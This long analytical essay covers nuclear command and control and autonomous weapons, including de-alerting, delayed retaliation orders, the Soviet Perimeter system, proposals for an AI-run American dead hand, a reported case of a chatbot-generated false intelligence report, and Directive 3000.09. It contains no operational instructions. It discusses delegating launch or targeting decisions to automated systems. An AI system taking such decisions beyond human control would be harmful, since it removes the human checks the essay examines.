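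Advocates point to 1991, when the United States took its bombers off alert and stood down missiles it had decided to retire, and Moscow took similar steps. Ford finds the precedent weak because a country can easily take weapons off alert if it no longer wants them, and both countries kept other missiles ready to fire.

The main objection to de-alerting is that it moves the time pressure to an earlier stage of a crisis. Two states with de-alerted forces would each fear being caught unprepared for war. If one began readying its weapons as a precaution, the other would see a preparation for attack. Whichever finished first would have a reason to strike while the other's warheads were still in storage. Critics compare this with the mobilisations of 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on moving before Russia was ready. Blair favoured de-alerting but conceded that the parties might rush into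 "breakneck re-alerting". The Obama administration considered lowering alert rates in its 2010 review of nuclear policy and decided against it for this reason.

Good verification makes the problem worse, because each side will notice at once when the other begins to ready its weapons, and the race will start sooner. With poor verification, either side may suspect cheating and keep a few missiles ready in secret. Ford suggests that the worst case may be that both sides cheat and each believes the other has not. The two forces would also need to take equally long to return to readiness, which is hard to arrange between a country that relies on submarines and one that relies more on land-based missiles.

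The objection is strongest against de-alerting everything. If the United States took only its silo missiles off alert and kept submarines ready at sea, an enemy that won the race could destroy the silos but would still face retaliation from the submarines. Blair similarly argued that having some forces already on alert, together with weapons the enemy cannot destroy, would stabilise a crisis. Partial de-alerting gives up some readiness for more protection against false alarms, provided the command system can still get an order to the submarines after an attack. Ford himself proposes leaving the missiles on alert but strengthening communications and missile defences, so that a president has less reason to hurry.

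### Deciding now and firing later

Winnefeld suggests separating the decision to retaliate from its execution. Under what he calls "decide under attack", a president who was unsure about a warning could order a retaliation that would begin a few hours later, with submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off immediately and whatever silo missiles survived. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, and the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and killed the president. A president who was certain could still order an immediate launch.

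| | Launch at once | Hold back | Delayed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | Retaliation | Perhaps no retaliation | Retaliation by the surviving forces |
| The warning is false | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call | The president cancels the order |

The scheme works because a false warning leaves communications intact, so a cancellation can get through. If a real attack destroys them, the order stands. Even after a real attack, a president who survived could change the response to fit what had happened.

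Winnefeld sees one remaining risk, which is that a president gives the order on a false warning and nobody can cancel it, because the whole command system has been lost in peacetime or the president is incapacitated with no successor at hand. He considers the odds of all this happening together minuscule. That seems right if the events are unrelated, but they may not be. Winnefeld mentions that a cyberattack might create a false warning, and an intruder able to do that might also be able to block the cancellation. Presidents who know they can cancel an order may also give it on weaker evidence, so more false warnings would lead to orders that somebody has to cancel in time. Such an order also means that the forces attack if they hear nothing more, whereas silence normally means they do not attack.

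None of this makes the proposal worse than the present choice. A president who doubts a warning today can gamble on launching or on surviving, and either could be a catastrophic mistake. Winnefeld answers two other objections. One is that bombers already provide a strike the president can call back. He replies that they are a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and may be unable to receive the message. The other is that a delayed strike makes silo missiles pointless, since most would be destroyed. He would keep them for an immediate response and in case the other weapons had a technical fault. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* lists "decide under attack" among several proposals to give presidents more time.

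### Artificial intelligence in warning and assessment

Another way to gain time is to shorten the steps before the decision. If software could reduce assessment from ten minutes to five, a president on Ford's schedule would have 15 minutes to decide instead of ten. Software might also compare data from more sensors than a human crew can watch, or detect that a pattern of apparent launches resembles one produced by a known fault.

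The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports that the United States is replacing much of its nuclear command system, which by some estimates consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. How much AI the new parts will contain is mostly secret. Military technology analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that using AI for nuclear early warning is not a current priority for the Pentagon. The public evidence fits that view but is too limited to confirm it. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reported that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, which could mean anything from drafting documents to analysing sensor data.

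Outside the nuclear system, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for software to support decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it, and for faster processing of intelligence. A nuclear crisis would probably grow out of a conventional one, so the president's advisers would come to the conference with beliefs that such software had helped form. According to Blair's account of NORAD's procedures, described earlier, intelligence that pointed to war could also reduce the number of sensors needed for a high-confidence warning. An AI error could therefore affect a nuclear decision even if the missile-warning system used no AI.

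Automation may also hide errors that a slower process would expose. Petrov doubted the 1983 warning because he could see that it showed only five missiles, with no radar confirmation, and he knew the satellites' weaknesses. A program that combined the sources into a single probability might have removed the clues he used. Because nobody has ever launched a large nuclear attack, designers would also have to train and test the program on simulations, and their only real data would come from quiet days and false alarms.

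Research on people who use AI gives some support to this worry. Defense One (2026) reported on a Wharton business school study in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on those results even when they knew them to be wrong. According to other research it quoted, AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions. Unlike the participants in the Wharton study, officers at a warning centre train for false alarms and know how serious a mistake would be, but they would also have less time.

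Whether AI helps therefore depends on how people use the minutes it saves. They can deliberate longer if they spend those minutes examining the evidence, but if commanders come to expect faster answers, both the extra time and the checks will be lost.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In 2024 the American and Chinese governments agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The agreement concerns who decides. In an incident in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, people made every decision, but AI had contributed to errors in the information they relied on.

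CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military describing a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Four sources told them that the military then made plans to intercept the ship. In extracts from their article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned operation, and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

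According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at a special operations command first asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and it combined public information with classified intercepts to reach its conclusion. The analyst then used it to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format seems to have led readers to take the report for an ordinary product of the intelligence system. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying what the systems produce.

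Every published account relies on CNN's anonymous sources. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, had not responded to a request for comment when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Nobody has said publicly what the ship was actually carrying. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that source's judgement. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, but China might have responded only with a protest.

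Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. The second use of the chatbot seems to have had that effect. Someone who reads a colleague's rough note may ask how the colleague knows, but may assume that somebody has already asked this about a finished report.

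Having more people review such a report adds little protection if they all read the same text. If ten officers approve an operation because of the same wrong sentence, they amount to a single check, just as ten channels offer little security if one stolen code works on all of them. Officials found the mistake here by checking the underlying intelligence, much as NORAD's officers checked their satellites and radars in 1979. They had time to do this because the ship was not about to attack anyone and a commander can call off a boarding party until it boards. Even so, according to CNN, they found the mistake only after aircraft were in the air.

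## What nuclear forces do when no order can reach them

In a nuclear war, an enemy would try to destroy the other side's radios and the people who use them, so every nuclear force needs a rule for what to do when it receives no orders. Silence may mean that the government has no order to give, that a transmitter has failed, or that the capital has been destroyed. If the force always holds fire in silence, an enemy can disarm it by cutting its communications, but if it fires, a broken transmitter can start a war.

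| Force | What happens if no order arrives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| American bombers in flight | They turn back | An enemy blocks a genuine order |
| American silo missiles | They stay put while an aircraft tries to relay the order | The aircraft is lost, or nobody is left to give an order |
| British missile submarines | The captain opens a letter from the prime minister | Depends on the letter |
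| Soviet missiles, with Perimeter switched on | A small duty crew may order the launch | The crew retaliates for an attack that did not happen |

### Bombers that turn back

In the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command feared losing its bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. It adopted a "fail-safe" procedure, which it also called positive control, in which bombers took off on a warning but turned back unless they received a "go" message. The turning point lay outside Soviet territory, and more than one crew member had to check the coded message.

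Commanders could therefore send bombers up on weak evidence of an attack, because a false alarm would waste fuel but wouldn't start a war by itself. The flights could still frighten the other side. In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the United Nations Security Council about American bombers flying towards its borders.

The drawback was that a bomber that missed a genuine order would go home. At the rate in the Air Force test mentioned earlier, one in twenty would have done so even without an enemy jamming the signal.

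The rule reverses once a crew has accepted a "go" message. The crew then continues to its target unless a recall order gets through. The procedure protects well against a false warning but does not protect against a false "go" message.

### Aircraft that keep a channel open

Another approach is to make a loss of contact less likely. Strategic Air Command first kept a command aircraft ready to take off within 15 minutes. From February 1961 to July 1990, it kept one in the air at all times, with a general on board. This aircraft, known as Looking Glass, could pass on orders if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground.

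Later equipment let the Looking Glass crew launch silo-based Minuteman missiles from the air. At the time the United States had 1,000 of these missiles and 100 launch centres, so an enemy could otherwise have paralysed the whole force by destroying the centres. With Looking Glass flying, the enemy would have had to attack every silo.

The command also automated the sending of orders. In 1968 it introduced a network that a person had to start, but which could then deliver the message even if an attack destroyed the command centres (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future*). Because the network only carried out a decision somebody had already made, it helped the always side with little harm to the never side. Looking Glass had the same advantage as long as the general was relaying an order. If no lawful leader was alive to give one, the general could order retaliation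 only with authority granted in advance.

### Sealed letters on British submarines

British missile submarines can launch their missiles without an outside code, and they may survive after the British government has been destroyed. Each prime minister therefore writes instructions for the submarines' captains. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* describes identical handwritten letters on all four submarines, each in a safe inside another safe.

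Before opening the letter, a captain has to establish that the state has stopped communicating. According to TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*, the crew listens for signals from the Royal Navy and the Ministry of Defence, and for new episodes of BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. The required wait is rumoured to be a few days.

The longer a submarine hears nothing, the stronger the evidence that its government has been destroyed. Suppose engineers repair half of the remaining ordinary communication faults each day. After five days, only one fault in 32 would still be causing silence, whereas a destroyed government would stay silent throughout. Listening to more stations helps less than it seems to, because a fault in the submarine's own receivers could cut off the navy, the ministry and the BBC together. A British captain can wait because the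 submarine is hidden, but a silo crew that waited several days might have no missiles left.

Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics* gives the four options that people generally believe a prime minister has:

- fire on particular targets
- do not fire
- let the captain decide
- hand the submarine over to an ally

A captain ordered to fire must still judge whether Britain has been destroyed. Under the third option, the captain must also judge whether retaliation would serve any purpose. An order not to fire gives up retaliation, but it need not weaken deterrence, because an enemy doesn't know which option the prime minister chose. James Callaghan, who left office in 1979, is the only former prime minister to have indicated a preference. He favoured retaliation, reluctantly and as a last resort.

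The list of options has no official source. After Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, the newsletter 20 Working Days made a freedom of information request about the letters. In *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, tompashby reported that the Ministry of Defence held no information on the options. A British defence blog, *The bomber will always get through* (2024), suggests that the letters matter far less than people assume. This is plausible because a captain would open one only if every surviving authority had failed to make contact.

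### Perimeter and the people in the bunker

The Soviet Union feared that American missiles could kill its leaders before they gave an order. Its answer was a system called Perimeter, better known in the West as Dead Hand. Horowitz and colleagues piece together how it worked, mainly from interviews with former Soviet officials:

1. The leadership switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
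3. If they registered one, the system checked for communications with the General Staff.
4. If the conditions for a transfer were met, authority to launch passed to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the missile silos.

Accounts differ on what happened if the line to the General Staff still worked. In Horowitz and colleagues' version, authority passed to the bunker unless an order to halt arrived within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour. Valery Yarynich, an officer who helped develop the system, said that it shut down if the line worked and no further explosions followed, on the assumption that someone was alive to order retaliation. Leaders who were alive but undecided would have had to act to stop the transfer in the first version, but not in Yarynich's.

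The command rockets are the best-documented part of Perimeter. The Soviet Union tested them from 1979 and put them into service in January 1985. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The first was apparently a command rocket that ordered the launch of the second. The United States had similar rockets, so they did not set Perimeter apart. The more important issue is who or what would have decided to fire the Soviet ones.

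Soviet insiders gave conflicting answers in interviews in the early 1990s.

| Insider | Account |
|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, Strategic Rocket Forces | The system existed and would launch all missiles automatically once activated in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich, General Staff | The leadership considered an automatic system and rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitalii Kataev, Central Committee staff | The system was operational by the early 1980s but not completely automatic |
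| Viktor Surikov, missile research institute | Engineers designed an automatic system, but Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |

Korobushin thus described the system as real, while Surikov said Korobushin had helped to stop it. The two accounts are mostly compatible if engineers designed a fully automatic version, the leadership rejected it, and the armed forces deployed one with a crew. Yarynich's evidence supports this explanation. In the early 1980s he visited Perimeter's spherical concrete bunkers, where a handful of officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Blair wrote in 1993 that warheads could be launched automatically, but later called the system semi-automatic. People therefore probably remained part of the system, though no published document settles the question.

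It is unclear how much protection these safeguards provided. The officers could refuse to launch, but deep underground they would have known little beyond the sensor readings and the loss of contact with the General Staff. An article in War on the Rocks argues more generally that keeping humans in the loop is not enough. A single nuclear explosion near Moscow, whether an accident or an attack by a third party, might also have produced both warning signs by setting off the sensors and cutting the line. The strongest safeguard may have been that the system was normally switched off.

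The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which Yarynich later called "utter stupidity" because the system could deter only an enemy who knew about it. But former Soviet officers said its purpose was to influence their own leaders. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed the leadership. This resembles Winnefeld's proposal to decide under attack. Perimeter makes a hasty launch by the leadership less likely, but creates a new risk that the crew will launch by mistake.

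Perimeter apparently still exists. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer in Russia's missile forces, said the system worked and had been improved. He added that it could launch only the missiles that survived an enemy's first strike, which might be few.

### Missiles that nobody can call back

As far as is publicly known, no operational long-range nuclear missile has a device that lets its owner destroy it in flight. Missiles on test flights do carry such devices, and in November 2023 the US Air Force blew up an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific after something went wrong. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed fitting them to nuclear-armed missiles, so that a coded radio signal could destroy a missile launched by accident or without authorisation.

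The main objection to letting a coded signal destroy missiles after launch is that an enemy who obtained the codes could strike first and then destroy the retaliating missiles in flight. Giving each missile its own long code would make guessing hopeless and theft harder. But officers would need all the codes within minutes, so they would have to store them somewhere accessible, and all the receivers might share a flaw. An enemy might even attack because it wrongly believed it had broken the codes. Jamming would not help the attacker, since a missile that received no signal would keep flying.

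The device would also have to work long enough for someone to realise that the launch was wrong. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes before the warheads separate and coast towards their targets. Petrov needed about 23 minutes to feel sure that the 1983 alarm was false, so a device on the rocket alone would probably have been useless by the time a leader who had launched on that warning learned of the error. Devices on the warheads would allow more time, but each would be another part that could fail or be attacked. The proposal looks most useful against a launch that officers recognise at once as wrong, such as one by a crew acting without orders.

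Designers must also decide where a missile will go if it is launched without a target. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. American missiles were reportedly set to hit the open ocean, but Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that Russian missiles would revert to their wartime targets if launched without a flight plan. An accidental Russian launch could therefore start a war where an American one might not. Both countries could reportedly restore wartime targets within ten seconds, so the ocean setting reduces the harm from an accident with almost no loss of readiness.

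### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear command to American officers, argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own because the time to make a decision was shrinking. Their article, republished by Air University as *America Needs a Dead Hand*, quotes a RAND engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target only six minutes after launch. They also worry that stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them.

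They consider three other remedies. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many American deaths before responding. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that the rivals faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. This approach would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part.

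Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option is artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks, and the system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described this as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI has many failures and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as a program can learn the board game Go. They also say their main concern is the shrinking time to respond, whichever solution the country picks. They still held to the idea in March 2024, when War on the Rocks published their *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

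In *Whither Skynet* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes the threat itself. He points out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance, so it would give the president more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can hit ports but cannot reach the command headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines have for decades been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington. He thinks Russia is building the new weapons mainly to get past missile defences.

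O'Brien also doubts that a computer would cope with the data. A Go program always has accurate information about where the pieces are, but an enemy would feed American sensors false information before a war, then attack the sensors and the networks behind them once fighting began. He would use AI to sort intelligence for human analysts but leave the decision to people. To protect their ability to make it, he suggests more mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, or letters of last resort on American submarines.

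O'Brien's remedies fit the problem better. Even if a surprise attack kills the president, a surviving submarine with valid instructions can still retaliate, and it doesn't have to do so within six minutes. Speed matters mainly for saving the silo missiles and for getting an order out before an attack hits the command system.

The proposed American system would also act on weaker evidence than Perimeter did. Perimeter required a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, while Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to its own assessment of incoming weapons. Evidence of that kind was wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Those false alarms would not have met Perimeter's conditions, but they might have met those of a system built to respond before impact.

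### Automated threats and the survey of British MPs

Lowther and McGiffin want automation to deter an attack on the United States, but a state could also use it to get away with an attack of its own. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but fear of the consequences would not stop a computer. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

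In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea on British citizens and Members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, Vladimir Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Western intelligence confirms that this system is on.

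Each member of the public saw one of these two versions, but the MPs saw both, in random order, because there were so few of them. The second and third studies also left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might allow an override. The table shows the effect of an automated threat compared with one that Putin controls.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
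|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The public in both studies found the automated threat more credible, but the MPs did not. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the MPs' average estimates of the chance of nuclear use as 39.1 per cent for the automated threat and 38.5 per cent for the other. Yet the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, with a net shift equivalent to about ten or eleven of the 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer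 was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) conclude that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first public sample clearly showed both effects. The earlier version also shows that the wording of a threat can matter more than automation. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. An explicit threat raised that estimate by about four points, and automating the threat added only about half a point.

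The survey also assumed away the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the system exists and is switched on. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that automation is software, which a state cannot easily show to an enemy. If a leader automates a launch but cannot prove it, the danger is real but the enemy has no reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even an uncertain claim might frighten an opponent, but their experiment did not vary how certain the claim was.

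### Which states have most reason to automate

Horowitz and colleagues argue that states unsure of their ability to retaliate are the most likely to automate their nuclear forces. A state confident that its forces would survive a first strike gains little from a faster response, and automation would still expose it to the risk of an accident. A state that fears losing its weapons or its command system may take that risk and automate its warning system, its choice of targets or the launch itself. A regime that fears a coup has another motive, because automation could let a few trusted people control the weapons without relying on the officer corps.

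Under the decision rule described earlier, a state that could lose its whole arsenal has more to fear from holding back. Horowitz and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, while American officials worry more about a false alarm. China is investing in AI to help its forces recognise an attack sooner, though this is far from letting a computer launch weapons.

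Perimeter fits the argument, but it is only one case, and fear of losing the leadership can lead to a different system. A single attack could destroy the British government, yet Britain relies on a handwritten letter and a submarine captain's judgement. It can do so because its submarines are hard to find. Automation is more tempting when the weapons themselves are vulnerable, because there may be no time to wait for better evidence.

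The states with the most reason to automate may also supply their systems with the worst data. Around 1980 the KGB developed a computer program, VRYAN, to compare Soviet and American strength so that the leadership would know when it needed to strike first. Soviet leaders already believed the United States was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war, and intelligence officers tended to submit reports that supported this belief. The program turned those reports into figures that seemed to confirm the leaders' fears. In 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, Moscow reportedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

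## What changes when the weapon selects the target

Even a fully automatic Perimeter would have launched missiles at targets that planners had already chosen. An autonomous weapon finds its own targets, using a description and limits on area and time that a commander has given it in advance.

For a weapon that selects its own targets, "always" means engaging every valid target within its authorised bounds, and "never" means engaging nothing else. The commander authorises the weapon once, but the weapon must distinguish targets from other objects every time something comes within range of its sensors. One misidentification can violate the "never" requirement even if every authorisation was in order.

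As a hypothetical example, suppose a weapon engages 95 per cent of the valid targets it meets and mistakenly engages one in 1,000 other objects. On a flight past ten valid targets and 500 other objects, it will make an average of 9.5 correct attacks and 0.5 wrongful ones, with a 39 per cent chance of at least one wrongful attack. If it passes only one valid target and the same 500 other objects, about a third of its attacks will be wrongful on average. The share of attacks that are wrongful therefore depends on where a commander sends the weapon as well as on its sensors.

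Better sensors would reduce these mistakes, but they would not help when the description itself is too broad, as in the earlier civilian radar example.

### What a person can still stop

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sorts autonomous systems by what a person can do once they start to go wrong.

| Operation | Who selects each target | What a person can still stop |
|---|---|---|
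| Semi-autonomous | A person | Any attack, by withholding consent |
| Supervised autonomous | The weapon | Attacks still to come when the person notices the fault and reacts |
| Fully autonomous | The weapon | Only later missions |

Human consent protects the never side only if the person giving it can see enough to refuse. The supervisor of a weapon may receive signals late and then need more time to work out what is wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open, because its indicator light had also failed. Scharre also gives the example of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where an inattentive driver who could grab the wheel has only the illusion of control.

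Scharre compares full autonomy to a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out how it behaved on coming home.

These categories don't depend on how sophisticated a weapon is. A landmine, one of the simplest weapons, selects its victims without any supervision. But sophistication does affect how well people can control a weapon. According to Scharre, people keep control of an autonomous system by predicting what it will do and correcting it when it goes wrong. A more complex weapon can cope with more situations, but its operators find it harder to foresee where it will fail. If the weapon is fully autonomous, they also can't correct it when it does.

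### How much harm a faulty weapon can do

Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the inherent hazard, meaning how much harm the system would do by performing its task wrongly in a given place, and on the time between failure and correction. For weapons, rate of attack, ammunition and range also matter.

If a faulty weapon makes a wrongful attack every two minutes and its supervisors stop it after 30 minutes, it can make 15 such attacks. If the same weapon needs consent for each shot, a person can stop it at the first wrongful attack. A weapon with six missiles could make only six wrongful attacks, but 20 well-armed weapons with the same fault could make 300 in the half hour.

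The benefit of consent depends on how carefully people give it. Suppose the operator judges each request separately and recognises a wrong target nine times in ten. On average, about 0.1 wrongful attacks will get through before the first refusal. An overloaded operator who recognises a wrong target one time in ten will let through an average of nine, which is not much better than the supervised weapon's 15.

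Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting program. Two of them, a missile and a loitering weapon, existed when he wrote, and the other two were hypothetical drones.

| Weapon | Control | Time in which it can find a wrong target | Wrongful attacks if targeting fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, an American missile | Semi-autonomous | At most about 4.5 minutes | One per launch |
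| Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon | Fully autonomous | More than 2.5 hours | One per launch |
| Drone that asks for consent | Semi-autonomous | The short flight of each approved missile | One per approval |
| Drone that does not ask | Fully autonomous | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

An operator has to fire a HARM at a known or likely radar, so they can consider whether that radar is in a crowded neighbourhood. A Harpy's operator can judge only whether attacking radars somewhere in a wide area is worth the risk. The Harpy also stays in the air more than 30 times as long, which gives it many more chances to find a wrong target. After a mistake, its operators can stop launching more, but they may not be able to recall those already in the air.

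A fault may also affect every weapon of the same type. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, but thousands of copies of one program can. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the International Date Line because of a flaw that testing had missed. A similar flaw in targeting software could cause a whole fleet to fire at the wrong targets.

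### Lower stakes and many more shots

A wrongful attack with a conventional weapon may kill a family or a friendly patrol, but it does far less harm than a nuclear detonation, so weaker evidence can justify firing under the decision rule described earlier. Applying the nuclear standard of one in a billion to every possible target would probably prevent a weapon from attacking anything.

Autonomous weapons may also carry out a great many attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Most of these drones still depend on a continuous link to an operator. If a force made 100,000 autonomous attacks a month and one in 1,000 was wrongful, that would be 100 wrongful attacks a month. A nuclear force tries to keep wrongful use at zero, but a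 force with many autonomous weapons has to decide what rate of wrongful attacks it will accept.

More frequent use also makes error rates easier to measure. As noted earlier, ruling out a yearly risk of wrongful nuclear use above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without such use. Testers could rule out an error rate above one in 1,000 harmless objects for an autonomous weapon if it encountered 3,000 of them and attacked none, which might take a few days. But the result would apply only to similar objects in similar conditions, and an enemy will try to change the conditions.

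Armies can learn from missed targets and wrongful attacks in combat, but they will not see all of them. If a weapon flies past a hidden tank, nobody may know the tank was there. If it hits a civilian car behind enemy lines, the army that sent it may never find out. A low error count may therefore mean only that few people were in a position to notice errors.

A nuclear missile has a clear moment of release, after which nobody can recall it, and launching a Harpy is also a decision to use force. But a drone that can return to base can go on patrol before any fighting has begun. Scharre points out that if such a drone is fully autonomous, it could end up making the decision to start hostilities. Even if the first shot did little damage, it could have far greater consequences in a crisis between nuclear powers.

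### Which Cold War safeguards carry over

Limits on time and area still work well when the weapon selects the target. A clock and a navigation system are easier to get right than a program that recognises tanks, and tighter limits reduce the number of harmless objects the weapon meets. In the example with 500 such objects, halving the number cuts the chance of a wrongful attack from 39 to 22 per cent. Tighter limits also make the "always" requirement harder to meet, because the weapon will miss valid targets that are outside the area or appear after the time limit. The area limit also fails if an enemy can feed the weapon a false position.

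An expiry time resembles Eisenhower's rule that a commander's advance authority lapsed as soon as anyone could reach the president. An expiry time is simpler to enforce because a timer can end the mission without anyone having to judge whether communications are back.

Coded authorisation is only partly effective for autonomous weapons. A code can stop a thief or an enemy from activating the weapon or giving it new instructions. But while a nuclear crew needs the code for the one act that matters, using the weapon, the code on an autonomous weapon protects the start of the mission, and the weapon then chooses each target without it.

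The designers of nuclear warheads could choose the signal that opens the strong links inside them, but the designers of an autonomous weapon cannot choose what an enemy's tanks look like, and the enemy can disguise the tanks or build decoys. An autonomous weapon also has to store the commander's intent, as a target description, throughout the mission, whereas a warhead cannot store the signal of human intent.

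Advance instructions can be used for autonomous weapons as well as in nuclear command. Some specialists call a written order for an autonomous weapon an advance control directive, after the advance care directives that patients leave for their doctors. It would specify the targets, the area, the time limit and the conditions under which the weapon must stop. A commander could write it calmly, with legal advice, and it would record who authorised what.

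Eisenhower wanted his commanders briefed in person so that they would understand the spirit of their orders as well as the letter. A weapon that selects its own targets can apply only what its designers and commanders have specified. They would have to foresee cases such as a radar on a hospital roof or a tank crew trying to surrender, or set limits tight enough that such cases are unlikely.

The two-person rule and a crew's right to refuse an illegal order hardly carry over to autonomous weapons. Two people can check the weapon's activation, but neither takes part in the later attacks. Designers can replace some of that protection by requiring matching identifications from two kinds of sensor. This helps less if the sensors share a weakness, as when a camera and a heat sensor both misidentify a farm lorry as an army one.

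### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, whose work on nuclear command appears above, issued the first version in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department revised the directive on 25 January 2023.

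Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The definition includes supervised weapons, whose operators can override them. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version, which used the term "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has barely changed.

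A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous. Homing missiles count as semi-autonomous if operators use them in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The same seeker could therefore belong in either category, depending on how operators use it.

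The central requirement is that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every target, though some autonomous weapons need extra approval from senior officials. Its more specific requirements include the following:

- The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- It must complete attacks within limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing.
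- It must have protection against tampering and cyberattack suited to the harm that could result.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off.
- Before fielding, tests must show that programmers can change it quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

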